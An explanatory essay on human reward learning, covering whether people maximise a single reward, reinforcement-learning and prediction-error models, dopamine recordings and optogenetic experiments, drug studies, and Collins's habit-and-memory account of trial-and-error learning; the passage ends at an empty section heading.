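# Human learning and whether people maximise any single reward

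## The claim and the two jobs of a reward

Learning is a lasting change that experience makes in what a person knows, expects or does, and much of it depends on reward. In ordinary use a reward is an outcome that people welcome, such as food, money or praise, but in learning theory it is a number that measures how good an outcome was. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have built theories of behaviour on that number. These theories can easily give the impression that people spend their lives trying to collect as much reward as they can.

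A more careful claim is that reward affects what people learn, but there is no particular reward that people always maximise, meaning that they always act to get as much of it as possible. Hardly anyone disputes the first part. The second part is true on some meanings of "reward" and "maximise" and unproven on others. It is also weaker than it may sound, because people may well be pursuing something at any given time, even if it is not always the same thing.

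In *Subjective functions*, the Harvard psychologist Gershman (2025) suspects that the search for a single "ultimate" objective covering all intelligence is misguided, because people are so good at inventing new objectives. One of his examples is Bruce Masters, who in 2014 set the Guinness record for most pubs visited, with 46,495. A liking for beer does not explain visiting that many. Gershman calls such goals essentially arbitrary because nothing dictates which one to take up, but people pursue them doggedly once they have chosen them.

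### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a learner uses the rewards that follow its actions to work out which actions to take. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a repeating cycle in which the learner observes something, acts, and receives a reward in the form of a single number. In a typical laboratory version, a participant chooses between two options that pay out with unknown probabilities and has to learn which one pays better by trying them.

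Rewards often come late, so a learner also needs an estimate of what is still to come. Theorists call this estimate value. The philosopher Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be worthwhile in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has a high value because it is a necessary step on the way to drinking. In symbols:

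V(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

The person's current situation is s, and V(s) is its value. R₀ is the reward in that situation, R₁ the reward one step later, R₂ the reward two steps later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, and it sets how much a later reward counts now. E means "expected", which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, assuming the person keeps choosing in the same way. If grinding and brewing each bring a reward of 0 and drinking brings 10, the value at the grinding stage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, the value is only 2.5, and a person that impatient might choose a glass of water instead. An ideal reinforcement learner makes the choices that maximise this expected sum.

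The formula works with any list of rewards, which is useful in mathematics but a problem in psychology. A program that learns to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives its points through an input channel that a programmer set up for that purpose. Juechems and Summerfield point out that nobody does this for an animal in the wild. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, likewise argue that reward signals always arise inside the animal. So the claim that people maximise reward explains very little until someone specifies how the brain decides how rewarding each experience is.

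### Teaching and target

A father praises his daughter whenever she practises the piano. Over the months, the praise leads her to practise after school without a reminder and to slow down for the hard bars instead of skipping them. Seven years later, she plays for the music when she is home alone, and would rather nobody came in.

The praise had a teaching role because it changed what she did and expected next time. For a while it may also have had a target role, as the thing she was trying to get. By the end it has lost the target role, but she keeps the habits it taught her. This cannot happen in standard reinforcement learning, because the number R has both roles. It corrects the learner's estimates, and it is also the quantity the learner tries to accumulate. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the two roles separate in natural agents and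 compares reward with sight. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a chair is, but the estimate is about the chair, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal could update an estimate of how good something is without being the good thing itself.

Learning from a reward might not make a person want that reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains how, using the example of a man eating pizza with his friends. The taste releases reward in his brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby, that the evening will be fun, and that one lifts the slice when hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward, so he becomes more inclined to go out for pizza with friends. Had he been thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have been strengthened too, and he would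 have moved a little towards caring about reward as such. By Turner's test, a person has come to care fully about reward if they reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. The pianist does not meet this test if she would rather play without praise than be praised without playing.

I would not lean on the pizza too heavily, and neither the story nor the test comes from an experiment.

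Turner was writing about artificial learners that do not plan with a model of the world. People do sometimes plan, and a planner who imagines several outcomes and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is using reward as a target. Turner also grants that some people care strongly about reward itself and that many care about it weakly. He thinks most people who were not really hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So the two roles of reward can separate, but the argument does not establish how often they do.

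Singh and colleagues cite a wide body of data against the idea that play and exploration are appealing because they were earlier paired with a basic biological need. This counts against a sceptic who might say that the pianist is still working for praise indirectly, because playing has become pleasant by association. A stronger reply is that her reward has changed from praise to music, which she now maximises. That reply doesn't challenge the claim about praise, and whether she maximises anything else depends on what "maximise" means.

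### Three senses of "maximise"

The claim that a person maximises a single reward could mean that her behaviour fits a description. Haas explains that neoclassical economists account for choices *as if* the chooser maximised an internal value function, without committing to a view of what goes on in her head. If she plays on Tuesday and swims on Wednesday, they look for a way to score playing and swimming that gives her choice the highest score on each day.

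It could mean that her brain carries out the computation. Neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain research, hold that the brain actually assigns a value to each option and uses it as a common currency for comparing things as different as a swim and a sonata. They usually ask people to choose between offers, infer from the choices how much each offer is worth to them, and compare those values with brain signals. In one finding that Haas reports, people valued larger sums of money less as the task required to earn them became more demanding, which let researchers measure mental effort in money. Such results support a common currency for the choices in the experiment, but they do not establish that one running total governs a whole life. Juechems and Summerfield prefer the view that the brain keeps separate scales for separate needs and acts on whichever need is greatest.

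Or it could mean that she aims to get as much of some reward as possible, and would act differently if she learned that doing so would bring more.

A person can maximise in one of these senses and not in another. An investor who panics and sells at every dip may want only to get as rich as possible, but she doesn't behave like someone who succeeds at it. The pianist's week may perfectly fit some scoring rule, although she has never thought about one.

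The claim that there is no particular reward that people always maximise therefore has to be judged separately in each sense. It is true of behaviour for any reward named in advance, such as money or praise, once people knowingly pass up more of it. It is a much weaker objection to someone who may choose the reward after watching the behaviour, and whether a single number can express every goal (the reward hypothesis) is partly a mathematical question. Whether the claim is true of what the brain computes is an open question. It is most plausible as a claim about what people aim at, since most people can name something for which they gave up money, praise or comfort.

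Gershman sees a difficulty with the view that people simply make up their goals. Some principle must govern which goals they make up, and that principle looks like another single objective. He proposes that people choose goals they expect to go better than predicted. On this view, a goal's worth depends on what the person already expects, which is why reaching the end of a maze is exciting the first time and dull afterwards. If he is right, the brain may maximise a single quantity. But people could maximise it in the computational sense without ever aiming at it, since someone who visits 46,495 pubs, for example, is unlikely to be doing so for the sake of a prediction error.

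### Fitness, pleasure, money and utility

Evolutionary biologists hold that behaviour serves reproductive fitness, or success in producing offspring that carry one's genes. Juechems and Summerfield object that this leaves out how an animal could learn, within its own life, which actions raise its fitness. Animals learn this from rewards, which need not resemble fitness.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. A creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each scoring hunger and thirst differently, and let creatures learn under each for 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but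 not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. It worked better than any function based on fitness, which rewarded the creature only according to whether it was fed. Every other function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. But some functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the creature ate too seldom.

The explanation is that thirst prevented eating in every world, so a built-in reward could encode that fact and each creature didn't have to discover it. The locations of food and water varied between worlds, so each creature had to learn them. Singh and colleagues searched the reward functions exhaustively rather than simulating evolution, and their result is not evidence about which rewards humans have. But it does refute the inference from "selection favours fitness" to "the creature's reward is fitness".

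Pleasure is a feeling, but the reward in the formula is a number that changes the learner whether or not she feels anything. The two often go together, but a hungry person and a full one may both like the taste of sugar even if only the hungry one wants much of it.

Money also differs from reward in that people can store it and exchange it for something else, whereas in the standard model, as Juechems and Summerfield note, a reward is gone as soon as it has updated the learner. They also cite research on taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful and fares high. If that pattern is general, people do not always maximise money, the reward that economists would name first.

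In economics, utility describes how good outcomes are relative to one another. Turner objects to treating reward as a kind of utility because a reward's effect is to change the learner. A music teacher who praises a sloppy scale encourages sloppy scales, even in a pupil who would rank careful playing higher.

### The mind as a prediction engine

If no single reward explains what people do, perhaps something other than reward organises the mind. One proposal is that the brain is a prediction engine, which mainly predicts its own input and corrects itself when wrong. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by Scott Alexander mainly about language models, describes human learning as one optimisation process inside another. Natural selection shaped the genome for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so it supplies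 ways of learning instead. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next. A brain that has to predict a tiger's next move does best by knowing about tigers, so it builds a model of the world. Alexander adds that a process can shape people without appearing in their thoughts. Someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction or about predicting the next sensation.

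To account for motivation as well as knowledge, the proposal would have to explain why people learn from reward. Prediction alone can teach a child that praise follows practice, but it is less clear why it should make her practise. The proposal would also have to explain why people have lasting wants at all. Someone who correctly predicts that a tiger will bite has made no prediction error, but still needs a reason to run. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas explores the opposite starting point, that valuing is more basic than perceiving, thinking or moving, though she does not endorse that strong version. Defenders of active inference try to explain why the person runs in terms of prediction itself. On their theory, the person expects to stay alive and acts to make that expectation come true.

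## How reward teaches through prediction errors and dopamine

A reward that arrives exactly as expected teaches very little. The evidence for this began with blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. In one version, a light repeatedly comes on before food until the rat expects food whenever it sees the light. The experimenter then adds a sound, so that the light and sound come on together before the food. The rat's behaviour shows that it has learned nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the usual explanation that the light already fully predicts the food, so the sound adds no useful information.

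*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how blocking disproved psychologists' assumption that an animal would connect a cue with an outcome as long as the two came close together in time. The rat does learn about the sound if the food changes when the sound is added to the light, for instance if the amount of food suddenly increases. So the learning depends on the difference between what the rat predicted and what it got.

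### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule for updating a prediction after every trial:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

V is the reward the animal predicts when it meets the cue, and r is the reward it then receives. The difference, r − V, is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each error moves the prediction. In *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, Diederen and Fletcher (2020) give the example of someone who expects £10 and receives £16. The error is £6, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the person will expect £13 next time.

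Suppose a monkey with a learning rate of 0.1 hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The tone's value starts at 0. The first drop produces an error of 1, which raises the value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9, which raises it to 0.19, and the third an error of 0.81, which raises it to 0.271. Each drop closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value rises most in the early pairings. It takes 22 pairings for the value to pass 0.9.

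Once the value has reached 1, the juice produces no error, so the monkey learns nothing more from it. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 1, or −1, and the tone's value drops to 0.9. The same omission after only three pairings would produce an error of −0.271, because the monkey would not yet expect much.

When an animal meets several cues at once, its prediction is the sum of their values. In the blocking experiment with food, the light has a value of 1 and the sound a value of 0, so the food produces an error of 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and the sound's value doesn't change. If the experimenter doubles the food, the error is 1 and both cues gain value. If the light and sound had appeared together from the start, the value would have been split between them.

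Dudhabhate and Costa describe several gaps in the rule. It treats each trial as a single event with no duration, so it cannot describe an animal that knows when to expect the food. It does not explain why animals are slower to learn about a cue they have often met without consequence. Under the rule, a sound that predicts nothing and is followed by nothing produces an error of 0, so it should not affect later learning. The rule also does not cover second-order conditioning, in which one cue gains value from another. If a lamp comes on before the tone and no juice follows, an animal can still learn to respond to the lamp, although r was 0 every time the lamp appeared.

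### Temporal-difference learning

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, which deals with timing and with second-order conditioning. Here the learner predicts value in the sense of the earlier formula, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. It could wait for all those rewards before correcting itself, but then it would have to remember every prediction it had made on the way. Instead it compares each prediction with the next one. A woman who expects a friend at eight and gets a message at seven cancelling the visit is disappointed at seven, and doesn't need to wait by the door to find out that her prediction was wrong. In symbols:

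δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The error δ (delta) is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. It is positive when things turn out better than expected or start to look better.

In the juice example, suppose the monkey can't tell when the tone will come, so its prediction just before the tone is close to 0, and suppose γ is 1 for simplicity. When the tone starts, no juice has arrived, but the prediction jumps from 0 to the tone's value, so the error equals that value. When the juice arrives, r is 1 and the monkey expects nothing further, so the error is 1 minus the tone's value.

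| Stage of learning | Error when the tone starts | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First pairing | 0 | +1 |
| Fourth pairing | +0.271 | +0.729 |
| Fully learned | +1 | 0 |
| Fully learned, juice withheld | +1 | −1 |

As the monkey learns, the positive error moves from the juice to the tone. If a lamp reliably comes on before the tone, the error moves to the lamp, and over many repetitions events long before the reward can gain value. Schultz and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with a rat in a maze, which may reach a dead end because of a turn it took many steps earlier. Once each place in the maze has a value, the wrong turn produces a negative error as soon as the rat takes it, since the new place is worth less than the old one. The rat can then improve its choices by repeating actions that bring positive errors and dropping those that bring negative ones.

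### Recordings from monkeys

Diederen and Fletcher estimate that a human brain has about 400,000 dopamine cells, most of them in two small areas of the midbrain. Many of these cells send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. From the 1980s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine cells in awake monkeys, and the 1997 paper compared those recordings with temporal-difference learning.

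In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired well below their usual rate at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and no other signal marked it. Juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again. Schultz and colleagues report responses like these in 55 to 80 per cent of the cells.

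The burst for unexpected juice, the lack of change for expected juice and the dip for missing juice correspond to the +1, 0 and −1 in the table's last column. In the same paper, the researchers simulated the full course of learning. Two cues came on at steps 10 and 20 of each trial and the reward arrived at step 60. With practice, the error moved to the earlier cue. The researchers gave each cue a separate adjustable weight for every moment since it had appeared, so the model could predict when the reward was due. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a cue in this way.

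Dopamine cells match the prediction-error formula only approximately. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that the cells normally fire three to five times a second. That rate can triple in a burst but cannot fall below zero, which leaves less room to signal a reward that is worse than predicted. Schultz thinks the dip is still informative because almost all the cells pause together and the pause lasts longer when the disappointment is greater.

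The way rewards lose value with delay also does not match a constant discount factor γ. In an experiment that Schultz reviews, monkeys chose between rewards at different delays. Compared with a reward after 2 seconds, a reward after 4, 8 or 16 seconds had lost 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its value to them, and the bursts after the cues also shrank as the delay grew. If γ were constant and two extra seconds took away a quarter of the value, six extra seconds would leave 42 per cent and fourteen would leave 13 per cent. The monkeys still valued the rewards after those delays at 50 and 25 per cent.

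Dopamine cells' responses also depend on the individual animal's preferences. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes monkeys that liked blackcurrant juice better than orange. After a picture that signalled an equal chance of either juice, blackcurrant produced a positive response and orange a negative one, as if the monkeys had expected something halfway between. This supports the idea of a common scale for different rewards, at least for two juices. In another experiment, the reward was certain to come, but after a random number of steps. The burst was smaller after longer waits, so the predictions behind the error drew on knowledge of the task as a whole. An animal that learned only from the latest outcomes would have expected less after each step without a reward, and the reward would have surprised it more. These results don't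 show how far people rely on such knowledge and how far on stored values or habit.

### Switching dopamine cells on

Recordings cannot establish whether the bursts cause learning or only accompany it. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence was largely or entirely correlational until researchers could control dopamine cells with light. In this method, called optogenetics, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine cells of a specially bred animal. An optical fibre in the brain lets the experimenter switch those cells on or off at a chosen moment.

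In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested the explanation of blocking by triggering artificial bursts of dopamine in rats. If rats fail to learn about the added cue because the expected reward produces no error, then an artificial burst should supply the missing error and the rats should learn about the cue. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the rats did learn about it. This result is hard to explain if the bursts merely accompany learning, because the cues and the reward alone would have taught the rats nothing new.

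Schultz describes a similar experiment with monkeys by Stauffer and colleagues. The monkeys saw two abstract pictures and got identical juice after each, but the researchers also stimulated the dopamine cells after one of the pictures. The cells came to respond more strongly to that picture. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys also began to choose it over a picture without stimulation, even when there was no natural reward.

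A natural dopamine burst lasts only about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that an artificial burst imitating it was enough to reinforce an action in mice. In another mouse experiment, *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, the researchers altered dopamine activity either when a stimulus appeared or when the outcome arrived. Only the change at the outcome affected what the mice learned, which fits the idea that dopamine mainly corrects earlier predictions.

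These experiments make a strong case that dopamine can cause learning, but what the animals learn is less clear. On the temporal-difference account, a burst of dopamine should add value to whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats received artificial bursts while learning about cues, with and without reward. The rats learned which event followed which, even when the later event was worthless to them, but the cues did not gain value. So dopamine may help an animal learn what to expect without giving each cue a value. The blocking experiment cannot distinguish between these two kinds of learning, because a rat that has learned that food follows the sound will also approach the food.

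### A drug study in people

Researchers can give healthy people drugs that act on dopamine, though they cannot usually insert fibres into their brains. Pessiglione and colleagues did this in 2006 with volunteers who learned by trial and error which of two symbols to choose. Some pairs offered a chance to win money, and others a chance to avoid losing it. *Computational psychopharmacology* describes three groups, which took L-DOPA (which the body turns into dopamine), haloperidol (which blocks dopamine receptors) or a placebo. *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* gives the doses as 100 mg of L-DOPA and 1 mg of haloperidol.

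The L-DOPA group learned to choose the most rewarding symbol more often than the haloperidol group and won more money. Brain scans also showed that the L-DOPA group had larger responses to reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. Diederen and Fletcher take this as evidence that dopamine-dependent prediction errors improve people's learning.

The result now looks less secure. The original study had only 13 people in each group, as *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out, and brain responses under L-DOPA were larger than under haloperidol but not reliably larger than under placebo. That paper's own results were in the opposite direction, and an earlier study of the same volunteers found that L-DOPA weakened the response to outcomes that were better than expected. In 2023, *Dopamine regulates decision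 thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* reported an attempt to replicate the original effect with the same task and higher doses, 150 mg of L-DOPA and 2 mg of haloperidol, and found no credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning or changed the response to errors. Both drugs lowered the volunteers' decision thresholds, meaning the volunteers made choices after gathering less evidence. The researchers suspect that haloperidol at that dose raises dopamine in the striatum instead of reducing its effects.

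Such a failure is only weak evidence against the theory, because a pill imitates a dopamine burst poorly. The burst lasts a fifth of a second, while the pill raises dopamine for hours, whether or not anything surprising happens, and the higher background level may even make each burst stand out less. But such failures do mean that the causal evidence is much better for rats, mice and monkeys than for people.

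### Whether dopamine carries one signal

If every dopamine cell sent the same reward prediction error, the brain would have something close to a single running score of how well things were going, but in the 1997 recordings a fifth or more of the cells did not respond that way. Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that a single number would not show which reward had arrived, so an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain must keep track of the kind of reward.

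Some dopamine cells change their activity when an animal moves. Schultz cites recordings from monkeys in which 12 per cent of cells did so around arm movements the monkeys started on their own, and 16 to 44 per cent did so during large reaches with the arm on the side of the body opposite the recorded cells. These changes lasted a second or more. They did not appear with small, well-controlled movements, which suggests they relate to general effort or arousal rather than muscle control.

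New things also excite dopamine cells, even when they bring no reward, but the response fades as they become familiar. In one experiment Schultz describes, monkeys saw a meaningless picture on 75 per cent of trials. The cells responded when it appeared, but their activity did not dip when it failed to appear, whereas it would have dipped for missing juice. So the response resembles an alerting signal more than a full prediction error. Errors about neutral events may matter as well, since Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found traces of them in rats (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025).

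The evidence on threat is harder to interpret. Unpleasant events such as a puff of air excite only 5 to 15 per cent of dopamine cells, according to Schultz, but cues that predict such events excited 35 to 65 per cent in some experiments. It would be odd for the warning to matter more than the event itself. Schultz suspects that the cells responded before the animal had told the warning apart from similar cues for reward. When researchers replaced the visual cue for reward with a sound and left the visual warning unchanged, the share of cells excited by the warning fell from 65 per cent to below 15. But later studies in rodents found dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum, at its rear, that respond to air puffs and loud sounds but not much to reward. Stimulating these fibres made the animals avoid things. By 2019 Schultz accepted that some dopamine cells might really help detect threats,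 although bitter quinine, which animals also dislike, did not excite them.

#### Action prediction errors

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of teaching signal in mice, also in the tail of the striatum. This signal, the action prediction error, is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left nine times out of ten when it hears a low sound, going left produces an error of about 0.1. Going left after an unfamiliar sound produces a larger error. The size of the error doesn't depend on whether the action is rewarded.

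In the experiment, a mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a short burst of tones. Whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high indicated which of two side ports had water. The researchers measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral striatum. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even when the mouse was wandering around an open arena.

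The signal shrank as the mouse learned, which a plain movement signal would not have done. Changes in speed and turning angle accounted for only part of this decline. The signal was also smaller when the mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not change it.

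The signal also affected learning. Nine mice that had lost the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than five control mice and never did as well, although they moved between the ports just as quickly. When the researchers paired a choice with artificial dopamine release in the tail, the mice became biased towards repeating that choice. The stronger stimulation had this effect across 13 hemispheres in seven mice, but the same procedure in the ventral striatum had no significant effect.

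An animal that learned only from action prediction errors would repeat whatever it happened to do, including its mistakes. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that reward prediction errors first make the correct action common, and action prediction errors then make it stable. Their evidence comes from one task in mice. Events in the task accounted for a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, compared with 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum. If people have a similar system, they may keep doing some things partly because they have done them before, which their current rewards would not explain.

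#### The causes of reward

Greenstreet and colleagues add a signal to the standard theory, but Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that the theory is wrong even about the dopamine that looks most like a reward prediction error. They proposed that dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward. A temporal-difference learner predicts juice from the tone, whereas the learner they describe looks back from the juice and works out what tends to come before it. The two are hard to tell apart in simple experiments, because a tone that reliably predicts juice is usually also the best candidate for its cause. A dopamine burst that moves from the juice to the tone therefore fits both accounts.

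Dudhabhate and Costa include this among several proposals that would replace the reward prediction error rather than amend it. They don't choose between the proposals, but they expect researchers to either improve the temporal-difference framework considerably or abandon it. The framework can explain some apparent exceptions. In 2013, for example, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no error. Temporal-difference learning can produce the same rise with a small change to how value grows with closeness to the goal.

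#### Schultz's reply

Schultz agrees that dopamine has more than one function, but argues that researchers can still separate the reward signal from the rest. The response to reward is short, intense and nearly the same from cell to cell, whereas changes related to movement are slower, smaller and more varied. The reward response has an early part, which comes before the animal has identified the stimulus, and a later part that reflects value. Experiments can easily blend these responses together if they measure activity too slowly or lack a clear moment when the reward arrives. The location of the cells also helps to distinguish the signals, though not sharply. In monkeys, Schultz reports reward signals in more than 70 to 80 per cent of dopamine cells in one midbrain area, the ventral tegmental area, and in fewer than 60 per cent in the neighbouring substantia nigra.

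Schultz's reply answers the claim that the reward signal is an illusion produced by mixing different responses. It is a weaker answer to Jeong and colleagues, who accept that the bursts occur but dispute what they mean. Work in mice on action prediction errors, six years later, partly supports him because it found reward errors and movement signals in different parts of the striatum. But Schultz had treated the movement-related changes as part of activating behaviour, and the mouse results suggest that at least one of them also contributes to learning.

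A reward prediction error may not need its own dedicated cells. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, built a model of a fruit fly's memory centre with 20 dopamine cells and optimised it to learn which smells came with reward or punishment. They did not require any cell to carry a reward prediction error. Individual cells came to respond to different mixtures of events, but a reward prediction error appeared in the pattern of activity across all of them. Recording one cell at a time could miss such a signal. A fly model cannot settle whether mammals' dopamine cells work together in this way.

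### Whether a learner aims at what teaches it

Even if the standard theory is right that dopamine bursts carry a reward prediction error, it does not follow that people aim at the bursts. In temporal-difference learning, the learner accumulates reward, r, and uses the prediction error, δ, only to correct its predictions. A learner that predicts perfectly collects plenty of reward and has an average error of zero. A learner that sought positive errors would do better to keep its expectations low. Gershman suggests that people choose goals they expect to go better than predicted, which would give positive errors a part in motivation, but this is an additional claim about how people choose, and the dopamine recordings do not establish it.

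A strong dopamine burst in response to her father's praise would suggest that the young pianist found the praise better than she expected. This could happen whether or not she had been practising for praise, so the bursts would not show that a person aims at the reward that produced them.

In an experiment on rats that Schultz describes, the effect of dopamine depended on its timing. The rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets, and the researchers gradually required more presses for each pellet. Stimulating dopamine cells when the pellet arrived made the rats willing to press more for it. Stimulating them at the cue that announced the pellet made the rats willing to press less, because the cue now led them to expect more than they received. If the rats valued every burst of dopamine, they would have no obvious reason to work less after an extra one. But they could still have been working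 for the burst at the pellet, since higher expectations make that burst smaller.

The best evidence that animals pursue dopamine itself comes from experiments in which they stimulate their own brains. Rats will press a bar to excite dopamine pathways through an electrode, and Schultz and colleagues note that they often prefer this to food and sex. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that kept pressing a lever for dopamine stimulation even when it came with a foot shock. These animals may be seeking the stimulation, but a pure teaching signal would also keep them pressing. Food stops producing a prediction error once the animal expects it, whereas an electrode delivers the same burst however well the animal predicts it, so every press strengthens the tendency to press again. Researchers therefore need tests that separate wanting or liking the stimulation from the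 strength of a learned action.

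## How much of people's trial-and-error learning relies on stored reward values

An action can become habitual even if the brain keeps no record of how much reward it brought. In the Rescorla-Wagner and temporal-difference rules, that record is a stored value that each prediction error raises or lowers. But people learning by trial and error could also just remember what worked last time, or repeat what they have done before. Their choices may improve similarly in each case, so we can't tell from a rising score how they are learning.

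### Learning which key goes with which picture

One task helps to separate these possibilities. People see a picture, such as a cat, press one of three keys, and then see whether they were right. The correct key for each picture stays the same throughout a block of trials. People know this, so in principle they need to find the correct key only once. The difficulty comes from the number of pictures, which ranges from two to six. The pictures appear in mixed order, usually 10 to 15 times each.

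People learn which key goes with each picture almost at once when there are two pictures, but only gradually when there are six. Working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while someone dials it, can easily hold what they need for two pictures. With six, a picture may not reappear for eleven trials. Researchers used to explain the difference by combining working memory with slow reward learning, which stores a value for pressing each key when each picture appears and matters more as working memory fills up.

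In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, the Berkeley psychologist Collins (2025) tested this explanation by reanalysing seven data sets with 594 participants, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. She reasoned that a slow value learner should learn from its mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, so if someone wrongly presses J for the cat, the value of J should fall, making K the more likely next mistake. For each error, she counted how often the person had already made that same error with that picture, and how often they had made the other one.

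When people had few pictures to learn, they avoided errors they had made before, but with six pictures this avoidance disappeared in four of the five data sets that tested that many. In two data sets, people working on large sets of pictures tended, late in learning, to repeat whichever error they had already made more often. Random guessing does not explain this, because enough guessing to produce the pattern would have lowered their scores far more.

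### Memory and habit together

The older explanation failed even when Collins let the slow component ignore errors completely. Working memory still has some influence with six pictures, and it would steer people away from old mistakes, so something else must be pulling them back. Collins proposes a habit process that strengthens whatever the person did:

H(new) = H(old) + α × (1 − H(old))

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and α is the learning rate. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a 1 in place of the reward, so every key press counts as a success. With three keys, each link starts at 1/3. If α is 0.1 and someone wrongly presses J for the cat, the habit strength rises from 0.33 to 0.40, whereas a stored reward value would fall to 0.30. In the version that fitted best, an error could strengthen the link less than a correct answer did, but never weakened it.

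Working memory does use the outcome. In the model, it stores a correct answer fully after one trial, but the memory fades with each trial until the picture appears again. Working memory also has less influence when there are more pictures than it can hold. For someone who can hold three, its influence halves when the number of pictures rises from three to six.

Suppose the correct key for the cat picture is L, and someone tries J, then K, then L. All three habits now have a strength of 0.40, so she has no stronger habit of pressing L than J or K. But she remembers that L worked and presses it the next three times, which raises the strength of that habit to 0.56. If she later forgets that L worked, she will be more likely to press it out of habit than J or K. An observer would see her preference for the rewarded key grow gradually, as it would if she had stored its value. With six pictures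 to learn, she may have forgotten about L by the time the cat returns. She may then press J again, which strengthens that habit instead.

Collins checked this in a simulation of 50 choices between two options that paid out with different probabilities. Habit alone performed at chance, no matter how good the better option was. When she added a memory that held only the latest outcome of each option and gave it half the control over choices, the habit process came to prefer the better option, much as a value learner would. Many experiments offer only two options, so researchers cannot compare one kind of error with another and could easily mistake a habit for a stored value.

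Collins compared the models using a score that favours a close fit to the data and penalises extra adjustable parameters. The memory and habit model had the best average score in all six data sets with reliable feedback, and it scored best for the largest share of participants. Some of the value-learning models it beat had the same number of parameters, so flexibility does not explain its success.

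In the seventh data set, 34 people received feedback that was accurate only 92 or 77 per cent of the time, depending on the block. The model combining memory and habit fit best again, but this time Collins allowed its memory component to blend several recent outcomes. Such a blend is close to a stored value, even if it fades quickly and covers only a few pictures. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the slow process ignores outcomes than that people keep no running estimate at all.

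Collins also tested a model that combined memory, habit and value learning. It reproduced the pattern of errors but did not fit better overall, so some value learning may have occurred without affecting choices enough to detect. The preprint of the study, *RL or not RL?*, concluded that people did not learn values incrementally in this task. The published version makes the more defensible claim that she found no evidence that they did.

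### A test of running averages

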